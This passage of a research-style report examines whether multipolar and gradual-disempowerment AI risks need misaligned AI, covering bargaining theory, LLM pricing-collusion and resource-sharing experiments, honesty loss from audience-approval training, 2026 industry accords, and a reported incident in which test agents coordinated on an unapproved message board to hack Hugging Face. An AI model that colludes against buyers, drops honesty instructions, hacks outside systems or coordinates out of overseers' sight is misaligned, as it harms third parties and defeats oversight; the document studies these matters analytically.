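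Fearon's second reason is that states may be unable to commit to a deal that both prefer. Suppose Weakville is a year away from superintelligence, which would raise its chance of winning a war to 95 per cent. It offers Strongland 75 for ever in exchange for peace, which both countries prefer to fighting now. But by next year Strongland would expect to lose more from a war than it could win. Weakville could then keep everything, and a faithful AI would advise it to do so if its government wanted that. Strongland knows this, so it attacks now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this kind of problem, more than private information, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

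In this case, capable systems serve their principals faithfully and everybody knows the facts, yet both sides get an outcome they consider worse than an available deal. But Strongland attacks only because it expects to gain more from a war now than from waiting. With the same 80 per cent chance of winning, it would accept a terrible war, with losses of up to 80. It would not start a war that it knew would kill everyone, because even complete subjection would be better. Well-informed leaders who want to live could therefore bring about extinction only by accepting some risk of it to avoid subjection.

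Fearon's theory also treats each state as a single actor. He notes that a war can be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the harm. He sets such cases aside, though he considers them very important in practice. They weaken Shulman's argument, which relies on leaders expecting to die with everyone else. A leader with a safe bunker and an obedient AI might accept a much larger risk to the population.

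### Does cooperation get easier as everyone gets smarter?

Kosoy thought aligned AI could solve much of the cooperation problem itself. Owners of faithful systems could ask them to design more cooperative successors. She thought even uncooperative systems would have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She wanted more research on this, but found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough.

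The incentive she described is easiest to see with two systems. Each could rewrite itself to keep a safeguard for as long as it could verify that the other was doing so. If the other refuses, the first has wasted only the effort of rewriting itself and checking. If the other accepts, both keep the safeguard. Among 10,000 systems, one system's decision to rewrite itself is unlikely to make any difference, so it has much less reason to make even that small effort. The method also requires each system to inspect another's real intentions and to know that nobody will replace that other system afterward.

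Shulman similarly thought that smart, aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between humans still developing the technology. Kosoy's solution does not help people who lose the race to develop it, or who deploy unaligned systems to win that race.

In the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Such an AI would solve Weakville's problem by preventing it from breaking its promise once it became stronger. But Strongland would first have to be satisfied that the AI had no hidden flaw favouring Weakville, and the side with the weaker AI would be less able to check for such flaws.

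David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, has a similar worry. He and his coauthors argue that people could each have a perfectly faithful AI representative and still lose out in major collective action problems. He says he isn't certain of this, and that the crux for him is the empirical question of whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

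His example is a group of local polities in a literal arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also use precommitment races or other exotic strategies that prevent a settlement. The less sophisticated diplomats might refuse to compromise for fear that a complicated power-sharing agreement would eventually leave their side with no power.

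In a precommitment race, each side tries to bind itself to a tough demand before the other does, so that the other has to give way. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would leave each with 30 (own arithmetic). If neither commits, they take 50 each. If only one state irrevocably commits to demanding 65, it gets 65, because its rival prefers the remaining 35 to a war. If both commit before either can see what the other has done, they go to war. In one equilibrium of this game, each state commits with 75 per cent probability, which makes war 56 per cent likely and gives each state an average of 38.75. Both would prefer the equal split. There are also peaceful equilibria, in which one state commits and the other gives way, but each state wants to be the one that commits.

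More intelligence, or better technology for making commitments, could help Weakville, which could not bind itself, but make things worse for these states, which get into trouble because they can. Much depends on whether the systems can see each other's commitments in time to make their own conditional on them. Faster systems could exchange more proposals in the time available, but they could also commit themselves before anyone had time to object.

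In the 2021 debate, Christiano thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among humans, so whatever helps existing institutions cooperate should help AI systems too. Critch thought coordination would be a qualitatively different problem for AI and wanted technical research on it. Neither view follows from the definition of intent alignment. So far, only early experiments with interacting AI systems bear on Duvenaud's question.

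Duvenaud also says that if avoiding a trap is cheap, "we might be fine", but if it is expensive, people might knowingly walk into it. In the example of the 10,000 firms, the trap leaves each firm worse off by about 9.4 per cent of the value of survival, so an enforced agreement would be worth almost any plausible price to the group. But each firm would rather let the others pay for the inspectors, which is another social dilemma. A government can solve it by taxing the firms, but there is no higher authority to tax governments that need inspectors for one another.

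## What have experiments and the conduct of AI companies shown?

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in groups, mostly by putting a few language models into a simulated market or village. These experiments bear on the objection if they show whether any system acted against its principal, who was harmed, and whether the harm could grow into a catastrophe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of such groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Roughly, agents miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but they still get in each other's way, come into conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate well in a way that harms others. Collusion complicates Duvenaud's question of whether cooperation gets easier as everyone gets smarter, because easier cooperation among machines could be bad for the people it excludes.

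### Pricing agents

The pricing experiments began with a simpler kind of AI. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists let algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. Nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to match a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raise prices again over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that firms would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

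Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with language models, which need no extra training. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and each leaves its pricing to a separate copy of GPT-4. Each agent sees the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own firm's sales and profits, and it writes notes for its next turn. It is instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions don't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival is a machine. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

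If each unit costs 1 to make, two firms competing normally in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Fish and her coauthors ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they repeated that profit mattered most, which led to profits close to a monopolist's and sometimes to prices above the monopoly level. In the other, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more units, but prices still averaged about 1.69. When they reran the profit-focused prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79. In separate work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

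The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such statements affected the prices, the researchers reset a run to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the run. The agent then charged substantially more than it had without the change.

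This harms buyers. The table compares the two benchmark prices for one round, using the experiment's demand formula. Buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay for them. The surplus figures are this report's own calculations.

| | Both firms charge 1.47 | Both firms charge 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Combined profit | 45 | 68 |
| Buyers' surplus | 72 | 33 |

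The firms gain 23 and the buyers lose 39. The other 16 is lost because some buyers who would have bought at the lower price no longer buy. In a similar experiment with auctions, bidding agents gained at the seller's expense. Agents whose prompt stressed low payments kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents whose prompt stressed winning.

Fish and colleagues describe merchants who have no intention of pricing uncompetitively but still harm consumers by handing their pricing to a language model. This looks like a good small example of structural harm. It is less clear whether the agents are faithful to the merchants. A merchant might ask the model beforehand whether it would collude, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it assured them that it would not. A merchant who relied on that answer and then faced an antitrust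 case would have good reason to feel misled, while one who only wanted more profit would have got what he asked for. So the experiment is a case of harm without misalignment or misuse only if the merchants would have been content with how their agents made the money.

The harm is also limited, because firms that charge more than the monopoly price lose more in sales than they gain from the higher price, so an agent that is good at making money has a reason not to go above it. This limit doesn't hold in the Production Web, because the automated firms can trade with one another and no longer need human customers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what pricing agents would do in Critch's economy. Competition also helped the buyers a little. When the two firms used different prompts, the agent whose prompt was about selling more undercut its rival and earned more than the rival did. The rival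 also charged less than it would have against a copy of itself.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods and chose quantities instead of prices divided the market between them. Critch imagines a similar division in version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where three automated organisations avoid a fight by splitting the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. They bargain successfully, but nobody represents the humans. Kosoy and Shulman hoped that capable systems would work out how to cooperate, and the pricing results suggest that this hope also requires the systems in the deal to represent everyone whom it could ruin.

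### Shared resources

Other experiments test whether agents harm themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same language model share a resource such as a fishery, talk to one another, and decide how much to take. If they take too much, the resource collapses. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between the agents was key to success.

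An invented example helps show what kind of failure this might be (own arithmetic). A lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If they each take 12, they empty the lake in the third month with 32 tonnes apiece, less than the 40 they would each have caught in four months at the lower rate. Even one greedy boat can cause a collapse. If it takes 12 tonnes a month while the others keep to 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month. The greedy boat has caught about 57 tonnes by then, but it could have caught 120 in a year by also keeping to 10.

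With so few boats and a long enough season, overfishing is mostly a mistake, even for a selfish boat. A boat that expects the others to overfish has a reason to take what it can, which may be why talking helped. But this problem is much milder than the one facing the 10,000 firms, where each firm gained by dropping its safeguard whatever the others did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also describes poor foresight as a possible cause of overfishing. GovSim has an optional prompt intended to correct this by telling each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount.

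GovSim can't show whether an agent would betray its principal, because its agents fish for themselves. If each agent worked for a different village, a collapse would hurt all five villages even if every agent had been loyal. The critic's argument assumed that intent-aligned systems would see a disaster coming, but the models in GovSim often failed to foresee the collapse or to agree on how to prevent it. These were 2024 models, though, and the larger ones did better. That gives some support to the view that cooperation gets easier with intelligence, at least among five parties who can talk.

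More capable models may still share mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. (Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.) The largest and most accurate models shared errors most often, and models from different companies shared them too. An organisation that asks several AI systems to check one another may therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

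For this dispute, the finding matters most where safety depends on a warning. If the honest advisers in Shulman's argument all have the same blind spot, they could all fail to give one. The study measured errors on benchmark questions, so it can't show how likely this is. But a shared blind spot could spread a mistake across firms and governments without any system turning against its principal, and the damage, unlike that from high prices, has no obvious limit.

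### Competition for an audience

A training experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to Critch's claim that competitive pressure damages alignment. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

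Text feedback gave the better results on average. In head-to-head contests, the trained Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, and the trained Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent of the time. Real people also chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models also became less honest, even when instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

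The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o, used as a checker, found each problem before and after text-feedback training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
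| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by more than a quarter. The abstract reports relative increases, so Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent appears as 188.6 per cent more disinformation. In the abstract's election figures, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's.

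This result supports critics of structural risk. The training produced models that disobeyed an explicit instruction to be truthful, which is a failure of intent alignment on almost any reading. The training also didn't involve a rival company. Each model competed with other versions of its own message, so a monopolist that trained on the same audience's votes could expect the same decline in honesty. Honesty declined because the training used approval as a proxy for a good message. Competition matters earlier, because it might lead a company to choose this kind of training, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accordingly lists selection pressures as a risk factor and not as a type of failure.

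El and Zou's figures also suggest that honesty would have lowered win rates only slightly, at least in sales. After training, the checker flagged 2.6 per cent of Llama's pitches. Even if every one of those pitches won only because of its false claim, and the company replaced them all with honest pitches that lost, Llama's win rate would fall only from 55.9 to 53.3 per cent, and the company would keep more than half of the improvement from training (own arithmetic). Under the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of false sales claims rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, while its win rate improved by only 0.08 points. The checker may have missed subtler deception, in which case honesty would lower win rates more. But on these numbers, a seller that screened out false pitches would be at little disadvantage, so competition would not force it to accept them.

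The harm in this experiment falls on customers, voters and readers, and is far from catastrophic. It would matter more if the same kind of training shaped systems that run companies, as in the story Christiano published in April 2021, where machines learn to produce good reports instead of good results. The experiment shows a small first step in that direction in two models that were already weak by 2026 standards.

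### A group of agents that broke the rules

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents under test together hacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board OpenAI had not approved. In this case, the agents acted against their principal and harmed a third party.

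The critic can count this as misalignment, since a faithful agent would have refused to join. A defender of structural risk can point to the message board and question how many of the agents would have done this alone. A single incident can't separate these explanations, because the agents that misbehaved were also reading one another's messages. An experiment might separate them. Fish and colleagues reset their market and changed one agent's notes, and researchers could similarly rerun a test without the messages, or put one agent with a clean record into a group that had already started misbehaving. If most agents behaved well alone and badly in a group, testing them one at a time would miss the danger. They would still be misaligned in the group, so this result would weaken claim (b) without refuting claim (a).

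### Companies and governments in 2026

Critch's revised story depends on boards that all wish the others would stop but can't reach an agreement. Anthropic behaved somewhat like one of these boards in 2026, in that it wouldn't promise to stop alone but wanted everyone to slow down together. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for the industry to coordinate its pace. The company might also have commercial reasons to want a slower race, so its conduct alone can't show how sincere its support for a coordinated slowdown is.

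The companies did reach an agreement of a kind. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. A law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
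- An internal team confirms that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

If the companies keep these promises, they will be doing the opposite of Critch's boards, which check less and less in order to keep up. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may build or release more powerful systems. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The audit reports go to the company's own board, so a signatory can't use them to find out whether its rivals are complying. A company that doubts its rivals has the same reason to cut corners as before. The accord also doesn't appear to bind the rest of the industry.

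Critch thinks competition can sometimes protect people. In his 2021 post, he endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation, which he regards as a benign robust process. The accord's outside auditors could in principle start such a market. But if the companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, because they would be competing for the companies' favour.

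Critch also named competition law as an obstacle to a bargain between boards, and it is a real one, because an agreement among rivals to build more slowly restricts output, as a cartel does. Those who enforce the laws against collusive pricing can't simply take the companies' word that their motive is safety. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat". The commission is also investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

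Shulman expected governments to intervene, and the American government has taken some steps. In June it set up a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and it later brought the six companies together. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that after the Force's first meeting, its chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said it had agreed on a path for implementing the accord. The Force has also commissioned a study of risks including model control and accountability. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord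 binding.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Official talks on AI had resumed only in May, after a gap that began in 2024. An incident channel is a sensible precaution against a flash war, since officials could use it to explain a malfunction before the other side retaliated, as long as the machines didn't act too fast for them to do so. The channel doesn't commit either country to building AI more slowly.

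Other evidence from the same months counts against Shulman. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and the president praised "tremendous self-policing" instead. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke at the signing in favour of working with AI companies over regulating them. According to RedState, the president doesn't want politics to hold the industry back, partly because of the race with China. This is Critch's mechanism applied to states. Each government can see some danger in going fast but a more immediate danger in going slower than the other.

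None of this refutes Shulman, who expected governments to act once honest, superintelligent advisers had warned them. No government had such advisers in 2026, and a leader who thinks extinction is a remote possibility will accept more risk than one who has just learned that it is close. The events of 2026 are better evidence about the years before that warning, when Shulman expected the harder coordination problems to arise. So far, the governments and companies have found it easier to agree on audits and talks than on any limit to the speed of AI development.

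Shulman also assumed that the advisers would work for the government. IANS cites a report that describes Washington as increasingly dependent on private firms to assess and control powerful AI systems, and says this will continue until the government can test the systems itself. If a government gets its advice from a model built by one of those firms, it needs the model to be loyal to the government even when the advice is to restrain the firm. A model could be perfectly aligned with its maker and still lack that loyalty.

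## Does gradual disempowerment need misaligned AI?

A model that is loyal to its maker rather than to the government that consults it is one case of a wider worry, that AI systems might do exactly what some organisation wants while the people inside and around that organisation lose influence. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could lead to permanent human disempowerment without AI systems ever coordinating to seize power. The conference paper has the same thesis as *Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer paper that Jan Kulveit posted in January 2025.

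The argument is that institutions treat people tolerably well today because economies, states and cultures have needed human participation to thrive, and so have usually benefited from looking after people. AI that does the work better removes that need. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' labour and has less reason to represent them. Decision-makers who keep humans involved anyway fall behind competitors who rely on AI instead.

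*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might fail to stop their loss of influence even if they notice and object, because a loss in one area weakens their defences in the others. Suppose voters want the state to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on changing the law and persuading voters, which lets them replace more workers. Meanwhile, the state acquires AI tools for influencing its citizens, which makes it harder for them to organise. The paper argues that the loss could end in extinction, because it would be global and permanent, and people need a lot of resources to live well.

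They also say that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. That goes against claim (c), at least for misalignment, but it does not refute claim (a). To refute (a), they need a scenario in which humans lose power even though the AI systems act as their designers intend and nobody chooses to cause harm.

### How much misalignment does the story need?

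Davidson says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that he has not heard such a version, or at least not one that disempowers all humans and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. One of the paper's authors objected to the plausibility condition because a danger can deserve attention even if others are more likely. Davidson conceded the point and changed "the convincing versions" in his summary to "the most convincing versions".

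The same author called reliance on misalignment an extremely weak condition, because current systems aren't aligned either. If every real system is at least slightly misaligned, claim (a) is true of any catastrophe AI causes and doesn't distinguish this one. The critic needs to show that misalignment helps cause the catastrophe.

Davidson accepts more of the paper than his dilemma suggests. He agrees that automation removes a check on harmful cultures, which until now tended to die out if they made their members unproductive or killed them. He also accepts that humans will stop making most decisions, but he doesn't count that as a loss if the decisions still serve people. He thinks aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than the people it replaces, and he compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

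Davidson finds the thesis most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and he doubts this state would last. Millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment, at more than a hundred times human speed, during the years that gradual disempowerment would take. If they are faithful enough to make progress, each improvement helps them make the next one. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. The systems might also neither help much nor sabotage anything, because they only care about doing well on whatever people reward. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it, though he allows that the attempt might fail or even produce a system that seeks power.

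Davidson's best attempt at a story with such systems has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for customers. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that takes more than 99 per cent of what it produces for its own pursuits. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, such as the view that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as any other use of resources, or that nothing 20 years away matters. Governments can't agree to stop because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its training data and code, and none of them trusts a rival's AI to do that. Davidson calls the story coherent, though he doubts that culture would change so much. The story is about misaligned AI, so it falls on the first horn of his dilemma.

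### The same story with alignment solved

Davidson then tries to reach the same ending with alignment solved. An aligned AI would warn people, so he supposes that companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. A company may not want to admit this even to itself, in which case its own staff and owners also lack honest advice. Governments want AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. As a result, nobody hears about the approaching catastrophe from a source they trust.

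A few people would still care about the truth. They could keep their share of the world's wealth by strategy-stealing (copying the strategies others use), as Christiano described, but Davidson supposes that their share is below 1 per cent. If people vote on how to use the resources of space, such a small minority would lose, because strategy-stealing can't turn a minority into a majority. The minority may also have wanted humanity to work out its future together, which they can't do alone.

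Davidson found these replies more convincing than he had expected and again called the story coherent. He still doesn't think it is a large danger, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that honesty may carry over to what they can't check. Employees have strong reasons to want truthful AI, and a company could use honest models internally even if it sold flattering ones. He also doubts that customers dislike the truth so much that no warning would get through.

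Alignment is "solved" in this story only in the sense that researchers know how to build a faithful system, but firms sell something else. A system that keeps quiet about a disaster its user would want to know about fails the intent standard, as the automated chief executive did over the aquifer. So the story still contains misaligned AI for most users, though not for those who really don't want to be told. It refutes the claim that a technical solution would be enough, but it does not refute claim (a).

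### Would anyone ask for the warning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was an early critic of the paper. He thought the story implausible if single-single alignment works and takes few extra resources. He expected people to ask their AI systems what each way of running a company or government would lead to, and to choose another way if all humans would lose control. His argument didn't require everyone to ask, because he expected shareholders, board members and officials to care a lot about whether they were about to lose their own power. Greenblatt allowed that some powerful people might use AI to mislead everyone else, but he couldn't believe that their organisations would mislead all of these powerful people before any of them had asked for advice.

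Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, set out in the comments under *Gradual Disempowerment* what he thought would have to hold for people to stay in control:

- AI is honest enough that its makers can prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements if they want to.
- No powerful society gives AI strong property rights before people are fairly sure that it is aligned.
- No war breaks out that might destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

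While these conditions hold, investors can see what their systems are doing and replace them, and politicians can change a policy that has obviously terrible results even if they can't follow how the machines carry it out. Roger expected the law to treat organisations run entirely by AI much like companies, with humans owning the surplus. (A reply warned that AI might manage those assets for owners who were effectively out of the loop. Such owners are safe only while the system reports honestly, so this comes back to Roger's condition about honesty.)

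He was not sure his conditions would hold. He put the chance that AI able to replace humans would secretly scheme at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance that it would lie grossly even without scheming at perhaps 10 per cent. He agreed that if a condition failed, the paper's feedback loops would make it hard to restore. But he thought the failure would also be disastrous in many other scenarios, so he would rather protect the conditions directly. Another participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put the probability of something like this outcome at about 40 per cent, and that of a direct takeover by scheming AI after countermeasures at 10 per cent. The 40 per cent also covers extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, so it doesn't separate the paper's thesis from the second horn of Davidson's dilemma.

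Steven Byrnes, who also commented, gave the best reason to doubt that advice would help. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela. He either didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something else, and he would have treated an AI adviser the same way. Byrnes also recalls that American officials outlawed some COVID testing early in the pandemic. He doesn't think they would have asked an AI whether this was wise. Junior officials would have asked about the standard procedure and senior ones about how to avoid embarrassment, and a faithful AI could have answered both questions perfectly.

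Byrnes was undecided about what this implies. If someone ends up miserable or dead despite having every chance to change course, it seems natural to say that his AI failed him. But people want incompatible things. A man may want to stay alive and also want never to question a belief that endangers him, and an AI that respects the second wish is following one of his preferences. Developers could build AI that puts survival first, but then the wisdom would come from the developers, who would be deliberately steering users through their product. The intent standard does not clearly settle such cases, because it rests on the assumption that the principal wants one thing.

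This weakens step 4 of the critic's argument, in which capable, faithful systems tell their principals what is coming. The effect is strongest for slow or partial losses, because few people would choose not to hear that they are about to die. Davidson similarly found it more plausible that advisers would fail to warn of a much poorer future than of everyone's death.

A defender of the paper thought that people who heard the warning and insisted on staying in charge would lose the competition. In his model, two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans ask their AI only for power, while team B's also require that they stay in charge. He predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

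Greenblatt replied that with alignment solved, the condition costs team B almost nothing. Its AI can pursue power exactly as team A's does, keep its humans alive at little expense, and defer to them only about how to use the resources in the long run. If the teams start level, B wins almost half the time. He then supposed that alignment was unsolved, that B stopped for a month to work on it with a 50 per cent chance of success, and that luck gave one team or the other a head start of up to three months. B now needs a head start of more than a month, which it gets one time in three. So it wins with its humans in charge one time in six:

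2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The chance falls by two thirds, and the whole fall comes from the unsolved alignment problem. Greenblatt's answer is convincing for the model as stated, but it doesn't help people who have no AI of their own or whose AI works for somebody else.

### AI that serves the institution

Kulveit's own answer to Davidson depends on whom the AI works for. He defines an aligned system as one that does what its developer wants and approves, and that resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Under this definition, he denies that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need misalignment. If an aligned system is instead one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, he agrees that they do. Davidson accepted the first definition but still disagreed, saying he would be much less worried about an AI that resolved conflicts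 between its developer's wants about as well as a fairly competent human.

Kulveit thinks AI in a ministry or corporation will serve the institution's interests, not those of the people nominally in charge. He doesn't believe that a few dozen people control the powerful states and companies even now. A chief executive or prime minister partly pursues personal aims and tries not to harm citizens or shareholders too badly, but also serves the institution's need to grow or keep its power. The leader gets money and status in return, and mostly makes this bargain without noticing. Kulveit also thinks nobody is seriously trying to build AI that is aligned with individuals.

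He poses his own dilemma for Davidson. If the American government's AI systems serve the government in general, no human has real power over them, and officials end up approving whatever they propose. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

The dilemma omits a third possibility, that the systems could serve the state under rules a legislature can change, as civil servants do now. Greenblatt had this kind of control in mind when he said people could vote to change an organisation that was going badly wrong. Whether humans keep power would then depend on whether they can still use the procedure for changing the AI's instructions.

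#### The king's revenue

Kulveit uses the British Crown's loss of control over its revenue to ask why formal power should keep translating into real power. A commenter answered that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne on stricter terms. James II tried again and lost the throne to a successor who accepted much narrower powers. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. After that, Parliament could win concessions from the Crown just by asking. On this reading, the equivalent story about AI is an ordinary takeover, in which machines overthrow some governments by force and the rest surrender.

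The violence is only part of the explanation. Another commenter noted that medieval kings had always depended on landowners and nobles, who valued the court as a place to settle disputes. A king's formal power had exceeded his real power from the start. Writers such as Voltaire also persuaded some aristocrats to give up privileges before anyone forced them to. Matthew Barnett, commenting under the paper, pointed out that economic change during the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, and he adds that people don't generally regard this as a bad thing.

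So an office can outlive its power, and the loss of power can be partly peaceful. But in each of these cases the power passed to other people, who wanted it and could use it. A minister who obeyed Parliament was disloyal to the king but still served other people. For all humans to lose power in the same way, AI systems or the institutions themselves would have to take Parliament's place, and British history has no example of that.

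#### Why wouldn't the office-holders change it?

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Kulveit gave a good answer about whether noticing the danger would help. He imagines someone asking a wise, honest AI about it. The AI confirms that humans are gradually losing power and says the remedy is a massive reform of government. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, so it offers mental health advice instead. The AI has told the truth and obeyed the law, but the person can't act on the warning.

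A legislature could still change that law, but too many offices might have to agree. Suppose five offices must approve any change to a ministry's AI, and each office's system correctly advises that the change would shrink the office's budget. If each approves with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the change goes through about 3 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). Constitutions divide authority like this to stop presidents from using the state for personal ends, but the same division would delay efforts to avert a disaster. It wouldn't necessarily prevent them, since a legislature facing disaster can abolish an office that stands in its way, and repeated attempts over many years could succeed even if each has only a 3 per cent chance.

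It is harder to explain why the state's AI would neglect the people. An AI that pursued the state's written aims would protect the people, and one that pursued the leaders' wishes would concentrate power in them. The story requires an AI that pursues the institution's growth for its own sake, and that goal must come from somewhere. If the AI acquired the goal through training on a proxy such as budget size, without anyone wanting it, the critic can call it misalignment.

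Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, describes how such a goal might arise without anyone acting in bad faith. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its governing document to favour world peace, while others want it to put domestic interests first, so the document ends up with a muddled mix of directives. Countries never work out how to cooperate, rival factions keep editing the text, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure. Everyone else permanently loses influence. This AI may be aligned by Kulveit's standard, since it interprets conflicting instructions reasonably. Whether it meets the intent standard is hard to say, because its principal is a body whose members want different things.

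This is probably the paper's best candidate for a scenario in which people lose power even though no AI disobeys and no one acts maliciously. Its weakness is that the leaders of the favoured power structure seem to keep their influence. Unless they later lose it too, the scenario ends in the second option of Davidson's dilemma.

Another co-author suggested what might remove them. Leaders could accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases with what they owned. The more leaders accept, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because they need power in the short term to have any later. Davidson thought this involved misalignment, since a leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, because the AI would be keeping its side of a bargain that the leader understood.

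#### A representative for everyone

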